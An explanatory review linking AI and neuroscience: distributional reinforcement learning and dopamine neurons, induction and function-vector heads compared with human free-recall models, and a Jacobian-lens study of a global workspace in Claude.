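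Bellemare and colleagues tested C51 on 57 Atari games. C51 had nearly the same design as DQN, an earlier agent that predicts averages. The table gives scores as a percentage of a human player's.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| Best earlier agent in the main comparison | 592% | 172% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |

The researchers first reported a mean of 1,010% but corrected it because they had let one game, *Atlantis*, run past the usual 30-minute limit. Even after the correction, C51's score on *Atlantis* was 5,199% of the human score, so the median is more reliable. C51's median was only slightly higher than the best earlier agent's, but that agent combined two other improvements to DQN that C51 did not use.

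### Why the gain was puzzling

Like DQN, C51 always chose the action with the highest average return. The rest of the distribution did not directly affect its choices, and Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that learning it made any difference.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lyle and colleagues proved that the distributional method behaves exactly like the ordinary one in many simple settings, including when an agent stores a separate prediction for every situation in a table. They also found that the distributional method sometimes does worse.

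The reason is easiest to see if each update mixes a little of the new distribution into the old one:

new distribution = (1 − *α*) × old distribution + *α* × target distribution

The average of a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of their averages, with the same weights. If the old average is 4, the target's average is 10 and *α* is 0.1, the new average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. Ordinary TD learning also gives 4.6, because it moves the prediction a tenth of the way from 4 to 10. The two agents therefore have the same averages after every update and choose the same actions.

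The advantage must then depend on something these settings lack. A deep network uses the same weights for all situations and has to learn its own representation of them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that ordinary training teaches a network to distinguish only situations with different averages, whereas distributional training also separates those with the same average but different distributions. Predicting averages does not require a network to distinguish the certain 5 from the gamble on 0 or 10. If the agent later finds a way to avoid the zero, the gamble becomes worth 10, and a network that already represents the two situations differently should learn this more easily.

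Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, also consider better representations a key reason for the method's success, though they describe why it works as an active research topic. The representation explanation fits the proof well because a table has no shared representation to improve.

Bellemare and colleagues had suggested several other causes. One is that a distribution can be a steadier target. In *Pong*, the exact timing of a reward depends on information the agent can't see, and C51 learned a distribution with two peaks, one for each possibility. Another is that C51's training formula is fairly easy to minimise. Early experiments with some other formulas were unsuccessful, so part of the gain may come from the training procedure rather than from the extra information in the distribution. It isn't clear how much each cause contributes.

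### Optimistic and pessimistic units

A brain would not need 51 probabilities to learn a distribution. A later version of the method, distributional TD, makes only one change to ordinary TD learning. It uses many units, each with its own prediction *V*, and each unit gives different weights to good and bad surprises:

*V* ← *V* + *α*⁺*δ* if the error is positive

*V* ← *V* + *α*⁻*δ* if the error is negative

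Suppose that the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance and nothing follows it, so the error is simply the reward minus *V*. A reward of 10 raises the prediction by *α*⁺(10 − *V*), and a reward of 0 lowers it by *α*⁻*V*. The prediction stops drifting when these changes balance:

½*α*⁺(10 − *V*) = ½*α*⁻*V*

*V* = 10 × *α*⁺ / (*α*⁺ + *α*⁻)

For three units whose two weights add up to 1, the results are:

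| Weight on positive errors | Weight on negative errors | Prediction | Rise after 10 | Fall after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |

In practice the weights are much smaller, so that predictions change slowly, but only the ratio of the weights affects where a prediction settles. Researchers call the unit that settles on 8 optimistic and the one that settles on 2 pessimistic. If the reward were always 5, all three units would settle on 5, so the spread of their predictions gives information about risk that the average doesn't. Statisticians call the values the units settle on expectiles, and a large enough set of expectiles describes the whole distribution.

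If dopamine neurons worked this way, the same reward could produce a positive prediction error in some and a negative one in others. For example, after training on the gamble, an unexpected reward of 5 would give the three units errors of 3, 0 and −3.

### Reversal points in mice

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested this prediction using a Harvard laboratory's existing recordings of neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine cells. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, they estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the neuron's response changed from a decrease in firing to an increase. Ordinary TD learning predicts the same reversal point for every neuron.

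The lowest reversal points fell between the two smallest rewards, and the highest fell between the two largest. When a mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (*R* = 0.58), so the spread was not just noise.

Another task used five different mice and three odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 had responses to the 50% odour that were significantly closer to their responses to the 90% odour, and 9 had responses significantly closer to those for the 10% odour. Chance alone would make about three neurons in total look optimistic or pessimistic. Nearby neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA, and that probably supply the reward prediction, varied in the same way.

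Reversal points could differ for many reasons, but distributional TD also predicts which neurons should have high ones. In the example, the unit that settles on 8 gives more weight to positive errors. Dabney and colleagues therefore measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed above and below its reversal point. Neurons with relatively steep responses to good surprises had higher reversal points (*p* = 0.00008), and this also held within the mouse with the most recorded neurons (*p* = 0.002).

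Finally, the researchers treated each neuron's reversal point and asymmetry as an expectile and searched for the distribution of rewards that best fitted all 40. The distribution they recovered had several peaks, close to those of the real one. A simulation of ordinary TD learning did not reproduce them. Unlike most decoders, this one was not trained on examples of the correct answer, because the theory specifies how to convert the neurons' responses into a distribution. But the researchers pooled neurons from all six mice, so the result doesn't show that any one mouse's neurons contain the full distribution.

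### Other explanations of the spread

Most of the neurons came from different recording sessions, so some might have seemed more optimistic only because the mice expected more water that day. Dabney and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the mice licked in anticipation, and found no relationship between licking and a neuron's optimism. They also recorded optimistic and pessimistic neurons at the same time in one mouse.

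A different learning rule might also produce the spread. In the 2020 model, a unit's error depends on a prediction for the next moment drawn from the whole set of units, so each unit needs information from the others. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020), in *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning*, proposed another way for the brain to learn a distribution, using a code that it could learn locally.

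The differences might instead reflect where the neurons send their signals. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati and colleagues fitted a distributional model to recordings from dopamine neurons and grouped the neurons by the part of the striatum, their main target, that they probably project to. In the model, two of the groups each predicted rewards more accurately than all the neurons combined, while two others consistently underestimated rewards. If each group serves a different purpose, pooling them could make several separate signals look like one distribution. However, in *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, Matias (2025) attributes the distributional signal to neurons that project widely.

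Some researchers have also questioned whether the brain has a probabilistic code for reward. Dopamine neurons could differ in their sensitivity to good and bad surprises even if no other part of the brain uses those differences to learn a distribution of rewards. Showing that the brain does learn a distribution requires evidence from the neurons that store the predictions.

### Risk in the striatum and the cortex

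Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked for this evidence in the striatum, where dopamine is thought to adjust predictions of reward. They trained mice to associate six odours with three outcomes, two odours for each:

- no water
- 4 microlitres every time
- 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance

The fixed and variable outcomes had the same average, and the mice licked equally for both, so a difference in neural activity would be hard to explain by preference or movement. The researchers also used two odours for each outcome, which let them separate a response to risk from a response to a particular smell.

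Researchers recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice with Neuropixels probes. Activity differed more between an odour with a fixed outcome and one with a variable outcome than between two odours with the same outcome. A decoder trained to distinguish one fixed-outcome odour from one variable-outcome odour also distinguished the other pair better than chance. The information was spread across the population, and fewer single neurons tracked risk than the researchers expected from the neurons' responses to odours alone.

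Lowet and colleagues tested whether dopamine was necessary by destroying some of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice before training. Neurons on that side distinguished fixed from variable odours less well, but they still separated rewarded from unrewarded ones. An intact dopamine supply therefore seems to matter more for learning about risk than about averages. However, the lesions spared some dopamine neurons, and information about averages could have come from elsewhere in the brain.

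The striatum has two main types of output neuron, D1 and D2, which dopamine affects in opposite ways. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lowet and colleagues proposed that D1 neurons represent the better outcomes in a distribution and D2 neurons the worse ones. Calcium imaging data from 945 D1 and 1,106 D2 neurons, in four mice each, fitted the proposal. In 25 other mice, the researchers excited or inhibited one type while a mouse waited for its reward. A model based on the proposal predicted the changes in licking better than most rival models, but a similar model that uses quantiles (values such as the median) instead of expectiles fitted about equally well.

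This is the strongest evidence that the brain learns more than an average, because it combines recordings with interventions. It is weaker evidence that the brain learns a complete distribution. The experiment used only one fixed and one variable outcome, so neurons that distinguish safe rewards from risky ones could explain much of the result.

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller and colleagues report a similar pattern in the primate anterior cingulate cortex. Neurons there made different predictions, which correlated with how asymmetrically the neurons responded to good and bad surprises. The neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from each kind of surprise. Measuring these differences in learning tests distributional TD more directly than the 2020 study did, because the theory is about unequal learning rates, which Dabney's team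 had inferred from responses after training.

### Maps of size and delay

Other recent studies have extended the idea from the size of a reward to its timing. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 per second discounts a reward three seconds away to 0.9³, or 73%, of its size, while a neuron with a factor of 0.5 discounts it to 12.5%. The ratio between the two is 5.8, compared with 1.8 for a reward one second away. Since this ratio doesn't depend on the reward's size, comparing the neurons reveals the delay.

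Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Sousa (2024), in *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describes the experiment, in which some odours predicted the same amount of water after different delays and another predicted a variable amount after three seconds. The researchers could decode a map of the reward's likely size and timing from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to an odour. On trials in which the mice began licking earlier, the decoded reward time was also earlier. This link between the code and behaviour is only correlational, and the analysis covered just 43 neurons from six mice.

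*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, from a separate group, also found a range of discount factors. A neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in another, so it seems to be a lasting property of the cell. If so, a brain area receiving the signals could learn what each neuron's response means.

### A counterpart, not an explanation

Ideas about reward learning have passed between AI and neuroscience several times. Data on how animals learn to predict inspired TD learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Schultz and colleagues then used it to interpret dopamine recordings. The transfer of distributional learning from AI to neuroscience is well documented, since Dabney and Munos worked on both the Atari paper and the mouse paper. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible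 Futures* (2025), Sousa's project began with a talk by Matthew Botvinick, who also worked on the mouse paper.

The algorithm gave neuroscientists a reason to re-examine variation they had already recorded. In several earlier studies, researchers had noticed that dopamine neurons differ in their responses to good and bad surprises, but had treated the differences as incidental, as measurement error, or as a problem for the theory. One of the first studies of reward probability mentioned them only in a footnote.

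This work has informed AI much less than it has informed neuroscience. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson wrote that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning" because the brain already uses the algorithm. C51's scores had already shown that the method works, though it may be encouraging that evolution arrived at something similar. The mouse recordings don't explain why it works. The best explanation, that distributions help a network form better representations, came from research on artificial networks. The recordings also match distributional TD rather than C51's table of 51 probabilities.

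One result from the striatum suggests that the benefit might be the same in both systems. Lowet and colleagues destroyed dopamine inputs on one side of the brain. On that side, it was harder to decode which odour a mouse had smelled, mainly because fixed and variable odours became easier to confuse. A network trained only on averages would probably confuse them in the same way. But losing dopamine could also impair the representation of odours for other reasons. A better test would make all the dopamine neurons respond equally to good and bad surprises while preserving their average signal, then check whether the animal adapts more slowly when the rewards change.

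## In-context learning and human memory recall

In-context learning, like distributional reinforcement learning, worked before anyone could explain it. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable language model continues with "small". It picks up the task from two examples, although its weights stay the same and it was trained only to predict the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers first noticed the ability in GPT-2 and that it became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3.

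Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is how often a model gets the right answer after a few examples of a task. Token-loss difference is how much better the model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. The two measures depend on different attention heads. One kind, the induction head, resembles a psychological model of how people recall lists.

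### The induction head

An attention head works like a searchable memory. Every token has a key, which the head searches, and a value, which the head retrieves. The head compares the current token's query with each key by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main characteristic of such a memory as the separation between what it retrieves and where it retrieves it from.

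Olsson's team had found induction heads in 2021, in transformers with only two layers, and named them after inductive reasoning. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model expect B after the next A. This takes two heads. For the sequence A B C A:

1. A head in an early layer adds a label to each token that identifies the token before it.
2. At the final A, the induction head in a later layer searches for a token labelled "A" and finds B.
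3. The induction head copies B, which raises B's score as the next token.

If a matching label scores 4 and everything else scores 0, the attention is:

| Token | Label | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 2% |
| B | A | 4 | 95% |
| C | B | 0 | 2% |
| A | C | 0 | 2% |

The rule works whatever A and B are, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair in training.

### An abrupt change during training

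Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (*e*^0.4) as much probability late in a text as early in it. Induction heads formed in the same period.

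The models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed as they would if the models were copying from earlier text. The models became better at completing "Dursleys" after it had appeared once, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

One-layer models showed neither change, since the label has to exist before a second head can search for it. To test this explanation, the researchers altered the design so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key. One layer was then enough for in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. Ablating induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers removed almost all of the token-loss difference.

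The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models and had as few as 15 training snapshots for some of them. They also noted that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Even in small models, copying does not depend on induction heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that ablating the feed-forward layer beside the best induction head harmed copying about as much as ablating the head, or more.

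Later work has partly explained the timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so an induction head takes about four times as long to form when the context is twice as long. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a method named after optogenetics to cut the first-layer heads' direct connection to a small model's output. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so the second-layer induction heads accounted for most of the model's accuracy.

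### Function vector heads

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. proposed that few-shot learning depends instead on function vector heads, the task-summarising heads in the EEG study by Pinier et al. Averaging these heads' outputs over prompts that demonstrate a task gives a function vector, which researchers can add to the model's activations for a prompt with no examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that adding a function vector raised a small model's accuracy at completing ABA patterns without examples from 1% to 86%. Random vectors of the same size didn't help.

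*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt identified function vector heads by computing a patching score, like the one in the EEG study, on prompts with ten examples. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks.

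Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, removing heads of each kind but keeping any that were also among the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function vector heads still reduced it a lot.

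Token-loss difference gave the opposite result in models with more than 345 million weights, where induction heads mattered more, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson's evidence is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because induction heads matter more for using a long text to predict its later words, and function vector heads more for learning a task from examples.

Induction may still help models develop function vectors. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that models learn first and partly replace. Researchers could test whether induction helps by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector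 heads still appear.

The categories are also less clear-cut than their names suggest. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some candidate function vector heads push the model away from the correct answer. In the ABA experiment, the function vector could not do the task alone. Disabling nine heads that retrieve the item to output reduced accuracy from 86% to 13%. A function vector seems to specify the rule, while other heads find the item it applies to.

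### Free recall and the temporal context model

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, which psychologists call temporal contiguity. They are also more likely to move forwards than backwards, an effect called forward asymmetry. Psychologists plot both effects by lag, the distance between successively recalled words in the original list. A lag of +1 means the second word recalled came immediately after the first in the list.

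The temporal context model, which Marc Howard and Michael Kahana published in 2002, explains both effects with a slowly changing record of recent experience. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) extends it. As a person studies word *i*, the context *c* changes to

*c*ᵢ = *ρc*ᵢ₋₁ + *βw*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ represents the word, *β* sets how quickly the context changes, and *ρ* = √(1 − *β*²) keeps its overall size constant. Memory links each word to the context just before it.

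Suppose that *β* is 0.6, so *ρ* is 0.8, and the list is "lamp, rope, bread, coin, leaf". Recalling "bread" brings back two things: the representation of "bread" itself and the context that preceded it. Each then acts as a cue for other words, with a strength equal to its overlap with the context linked to that word. If the two cues count equally, the results are:

| Word | Lag | Cue from "bread" | Cue from earlier context | Average |
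|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | −2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| rope | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| coin | +1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| leaf | +2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The earlier context cues neighbours on both sides equally, but "bread" itself cues only later words, because it joined the context only after it appeared. CMR therefore makes "coin" the most likely next word, with a fair chance of going back to "rope".

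Some neural evidence supports this account of human memory. In *Neural Temporal Context Reinstatement of Event Structure During Memory Recall*, Lohnas, Healey and Davachi report brain activity consistent with people reinstating earlier temporal context during recall, and CMR predicted their results.

### The same profile in attention heads

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, tested whether induction heads show the same pattern. They gave language models a list of 100 common words in random order, followed by the same list again. For each word in the second copy, they measured a head's attention to the words around that word's first occurrence. In GPT-2, induction heads attended most to the word right after the first occurrence, more to near neighbours than to distant ones, and more to later words than to earlier ones.

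They also showed that CMR has nearly the same structure as one version of the induction circuit. In this version, the first head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieves its position, and the second head uses that position to find the following word. CMR does the same with context in place of position. However, CMR's context changes one word at a time, while a transformer can assign all its positions at once. CMR also weights memories by their raw similarity instead of applying softmax.

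Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to the attention heads of 12 models, including GPT-2, eight Pythia models and Llama 3 8B. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable settings. The fitted values of *β* were similar to those for people.

This fit is less impressive than it looks, because researchers define an induction head by its attention to the word after a match, which guarantees a peak at +1. A bell curve is also a weak alternative to CMR because it is symmetrical around its peak. Each fit used four settings to match only 11 points, from lag −5 to lag +5. CMR also fitted some heads that were not induction heads. The gradual fall in attention on either side of the peak is more informative, because simple copying doesn't require it.

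In most models, ablating the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR impaired in-context learning more than ablating random heads did. But Ji-An and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens, so the result doesn't show that these heads matter for learning tasks from examples. They acknowledge that the heads might matter for reasons other than how they resemble human memory, and that CMR may not describe how larger models work.

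Models and people also differ in what they recall. Indiana University's *Temporal coding in neural populations* describes a test in which language models' outputs showed a very strong preference for the next item. This preference almost disappeared after researchers ablated the induction heads. The page contrasts this local, forward copying with human recall, which reinstates a broader context. A person who remembers "bread" may well go back to an earlier word, "rope", but training a model to continue text does little to encourage this kind of backward recall.

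*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* more directly compares the steps that people and transformers follow. A small transformer solved a task by first binding each item to its label and then searching for the matching item. People's mouse movements suggested they used the same two steps. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than similar recall curves, but it doesn't show how the brain carries out the steps.

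### Transformers and models of the hippocampus

A separate comparison starts from the hippocampus, which is important for both memory and navigation. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine is a neuroscience model that learns to predict what an animal will see next as it moves. Suppose the animal sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then goes west, the model should predict the cat, even though the animal has never taken that step.

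The model keeps a code for its location, *g*, and stores what it saw, *x*, at each place. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that its method of retrieving a memory simplifies to approximately

prediction = Σ (*g*ₙₒw · *g*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

After the last step west, the location code is most similar to the one stored with the cat, so the cat contributes most to the prediction. This is attention without softmax, with locations as the queries and keys and sights as the values.

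Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer with the same arrangement. Its position codes changed with each movement instead of counting tokens. After training, some of these codes resembled grid cells, and the units that computed attention resembled place cells. The transformer learned faster than the original model, but the researchers had not optimised the original's code and did not claim the comparison was fair.

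Quanta Magazine's *How Transformers Seem to Mimic Parts of the Brain* (2022) described the hippocampus as basically a transformer "in disguise". The paper it covered claims only that transformers are mathematically close to certain models of the hippocampus. Ordinary language models lack the paper's modified position codes, and whether a network develops grid-like units can depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

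The mathematics is also not unique to the hippocampus. Other researchers have linked attention to Hopfield networks, a 1982 model of memory, and Bricken links it to sparse distributed memory, another theory of human memory. All these systems compare a cue with stored patterns and favour the closest ones. Any memory that works this way will somewhat resemble attention, so the resemblance is weak evidence for a specific shared mechanism.

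As far as the evidence shows, the attention mechanism was not based on these theories. Whittington and colleagues write that transformers were developed without the brain in mind, and memory researchers compared induction heads with CMR after the heads were already known.

### Tests against recordings from neurons

The most direct neural test so far is *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, in which Katlowitz and colleagues recorded single neurons in the human hippocampus while people listened to podcasts. The participants were ten people with epilepsy who listened for about 45 minutes, according to Al Bayan's news report on the study, *أدمغتنا تحلل رموز اللغة كما تفعل نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The neurons' response to a word depended partly on the words before it. Samuel Nastase writes in his review on *Open reviews* that the influence of each earlier word corresponded to a language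 model's attention weights.

This evidence is correlational and concerns attention in general, not induction heads. Both neurons and attention heads may give more weight to recent words, so the important comparison is between earlier words at the same distance. The hippocampus may also receive the result of an attention-like operation performed elsewhere in the brain. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language, and *The neuroscience of transformers* proposes that columns of cells in the cortex perform such an operation.

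Other recordings fit parts of the theory. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found separate groups of human neurons for items and their context, whose coordinated activity supports memory for items and context together. CMR requires such a separation, but so do many other theories of memory. Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People* describes hippocampal cells that responded to a noun and again to a pronoun referring to it. These cells retrieved the earlier item itself, whereas an induction head retrieves the item that followed it.

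*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* reports that a model that searches for similar earlier passages improved predictions of brain responses measured with fMRI by 20%. This suggests that repeated patterns in a text affect brain activity, but not that the brain finds them the same way the model does.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The existing evidence supports the view that both systems use a cue to retrieve things that occurred near it before. The case that they use the same procedure is much weaker, partly because the two versions of the induction circuit make the link between items at different times. The version in the A B C A example attaches A to B when B first appears. CMR, like the other version, retrieves A's earlier context only when A returns.

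Recordings from people with implanted electrodes could separate these possibilities. Researchers could show a list of words, repeat one of them, and look for the activity that its neighbours had originally produced. Suppose that "bread" returns:

| Procedure | While studying "coin" | When "bread" returns |
|---|---|---|
| Label each word with the previous one | Activity binds "coin" to "bread" | "Coin" activity returns directly |
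| CMR | Activity binds "coin" to a gradually changing context | Earlier context returns first, then "coin" strongly and "rope" more weakly |

If the earlier context returned first and its strength predicted which neighbour a person recalled, that would strongly support CMR. If "coin" activity returned without any earlier context, that would be evidence against CMR, although the simpler induction circuit could still be right. Researchers would have to use random lists, because in ordinary speech a listener may predict the next word from general knowledge.

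Causal evidence would have to come mainly from animals. After an animal has learned a new sequence, researchers could silence part of its hippocampus just as one item reappears. If that part functions like an induction head, the animal should still recognise the item but fail to anticipate the next one. If it anticipates the next item as well as before, that part is not necessary for the retrieval step.

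## The global workspace, from brain theory to language models

Global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious, has influenced interpretability more directly than theories of human memory have. Researchers at Anthropic used it to decide what to look for inside a language model. Two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory suggested further tests before the researchers published the work in July 2026.

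### The theory and the evidence from brains

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In this account, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which work in parallel and mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. For example, someone who notices that a kettle is boiling can mention it, remember it or turn it off.

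Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux, Lionel Naccache and others developed this into a theory about neurons. They proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long axons, spread across the brain but most common in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. These neurons amplify one representation, sustain it and share it.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs of this process. The first is ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that a person consciously sees, brain activity suddenly grows, spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas, and persists. A stimulus too weak to see produces only a brief, limited wave of activity in specialised areas. When researchers repeatedly show the same stimulus at the threshold of awareness, the brain's responses can fall into two groups, with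 few in between.

The other sign is limited capacity. People counting the passes in a ball game often fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains that, according to the theory, information about the gorilla loses the competition to enter the workspace.

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, action and speech, from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of information is nothing more than having it in the workspace. Other researchers think that experience requires something more, perhaps a biological brain. The researchers who ran the experiments on language models studied access and take no position on experience.

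### The Jacobian lens

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers noted that standard language models did not seem to have a global workspace. Some researchers had proposed building one into a network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues instead looked for a workspace that had formed during training. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model.

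Neuroscientists usually judge whether people are conscious of something by whether they can report it, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For one layer, it works as follows:

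1. Run a prompt through the model and record the residual stream *h*(*t*) at each position *t*.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in *h*(*t*) would affect *f*(*t*′), the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position and every later one.
3. Average the results over all these pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

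4. To read an activation *h*, multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the vector, and *W* is the table of weights that turns it into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that occur only in one context. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 on three prompts, and the score for "the" by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens links the direction to "spider". An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies *W* directly, as if every layer used the same direction for a given word.

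The J-lens gives every token a direction in each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be produced by summing only a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. This is a form of sparse coding in which each dictionary entry corresponds to a token. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most a tenth of the variance.

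In the first third of the model, the lists were mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, they contained concepts that often persisted from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they showed the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace.

### Unspoken words and intermediate steps

The way the J-lens works guarantees some connection between the J-space and what the model says. To test whether the J-space matters more than other activity, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers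 in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

The J-space can also hold words unrelated to what the model is writing. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The copied text contained no arithmetic, but the J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When they asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" appeared. But mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to focus on it, which weakens the evidence that the model controls what the J-space holds. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant did reduce its presence, though not to zero.

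Swaps showed that the model uses some of these words as steps towards an answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

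Swapping the animal worked earlier in the model than swapping the number, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full results, however, swaps at normal strength worked in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries but none of the 48 with number words. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions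 for number words may not match how it represents numbers.

### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

According to the theory, people can carry out well-practised tasks without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. The table shows the results of replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
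|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

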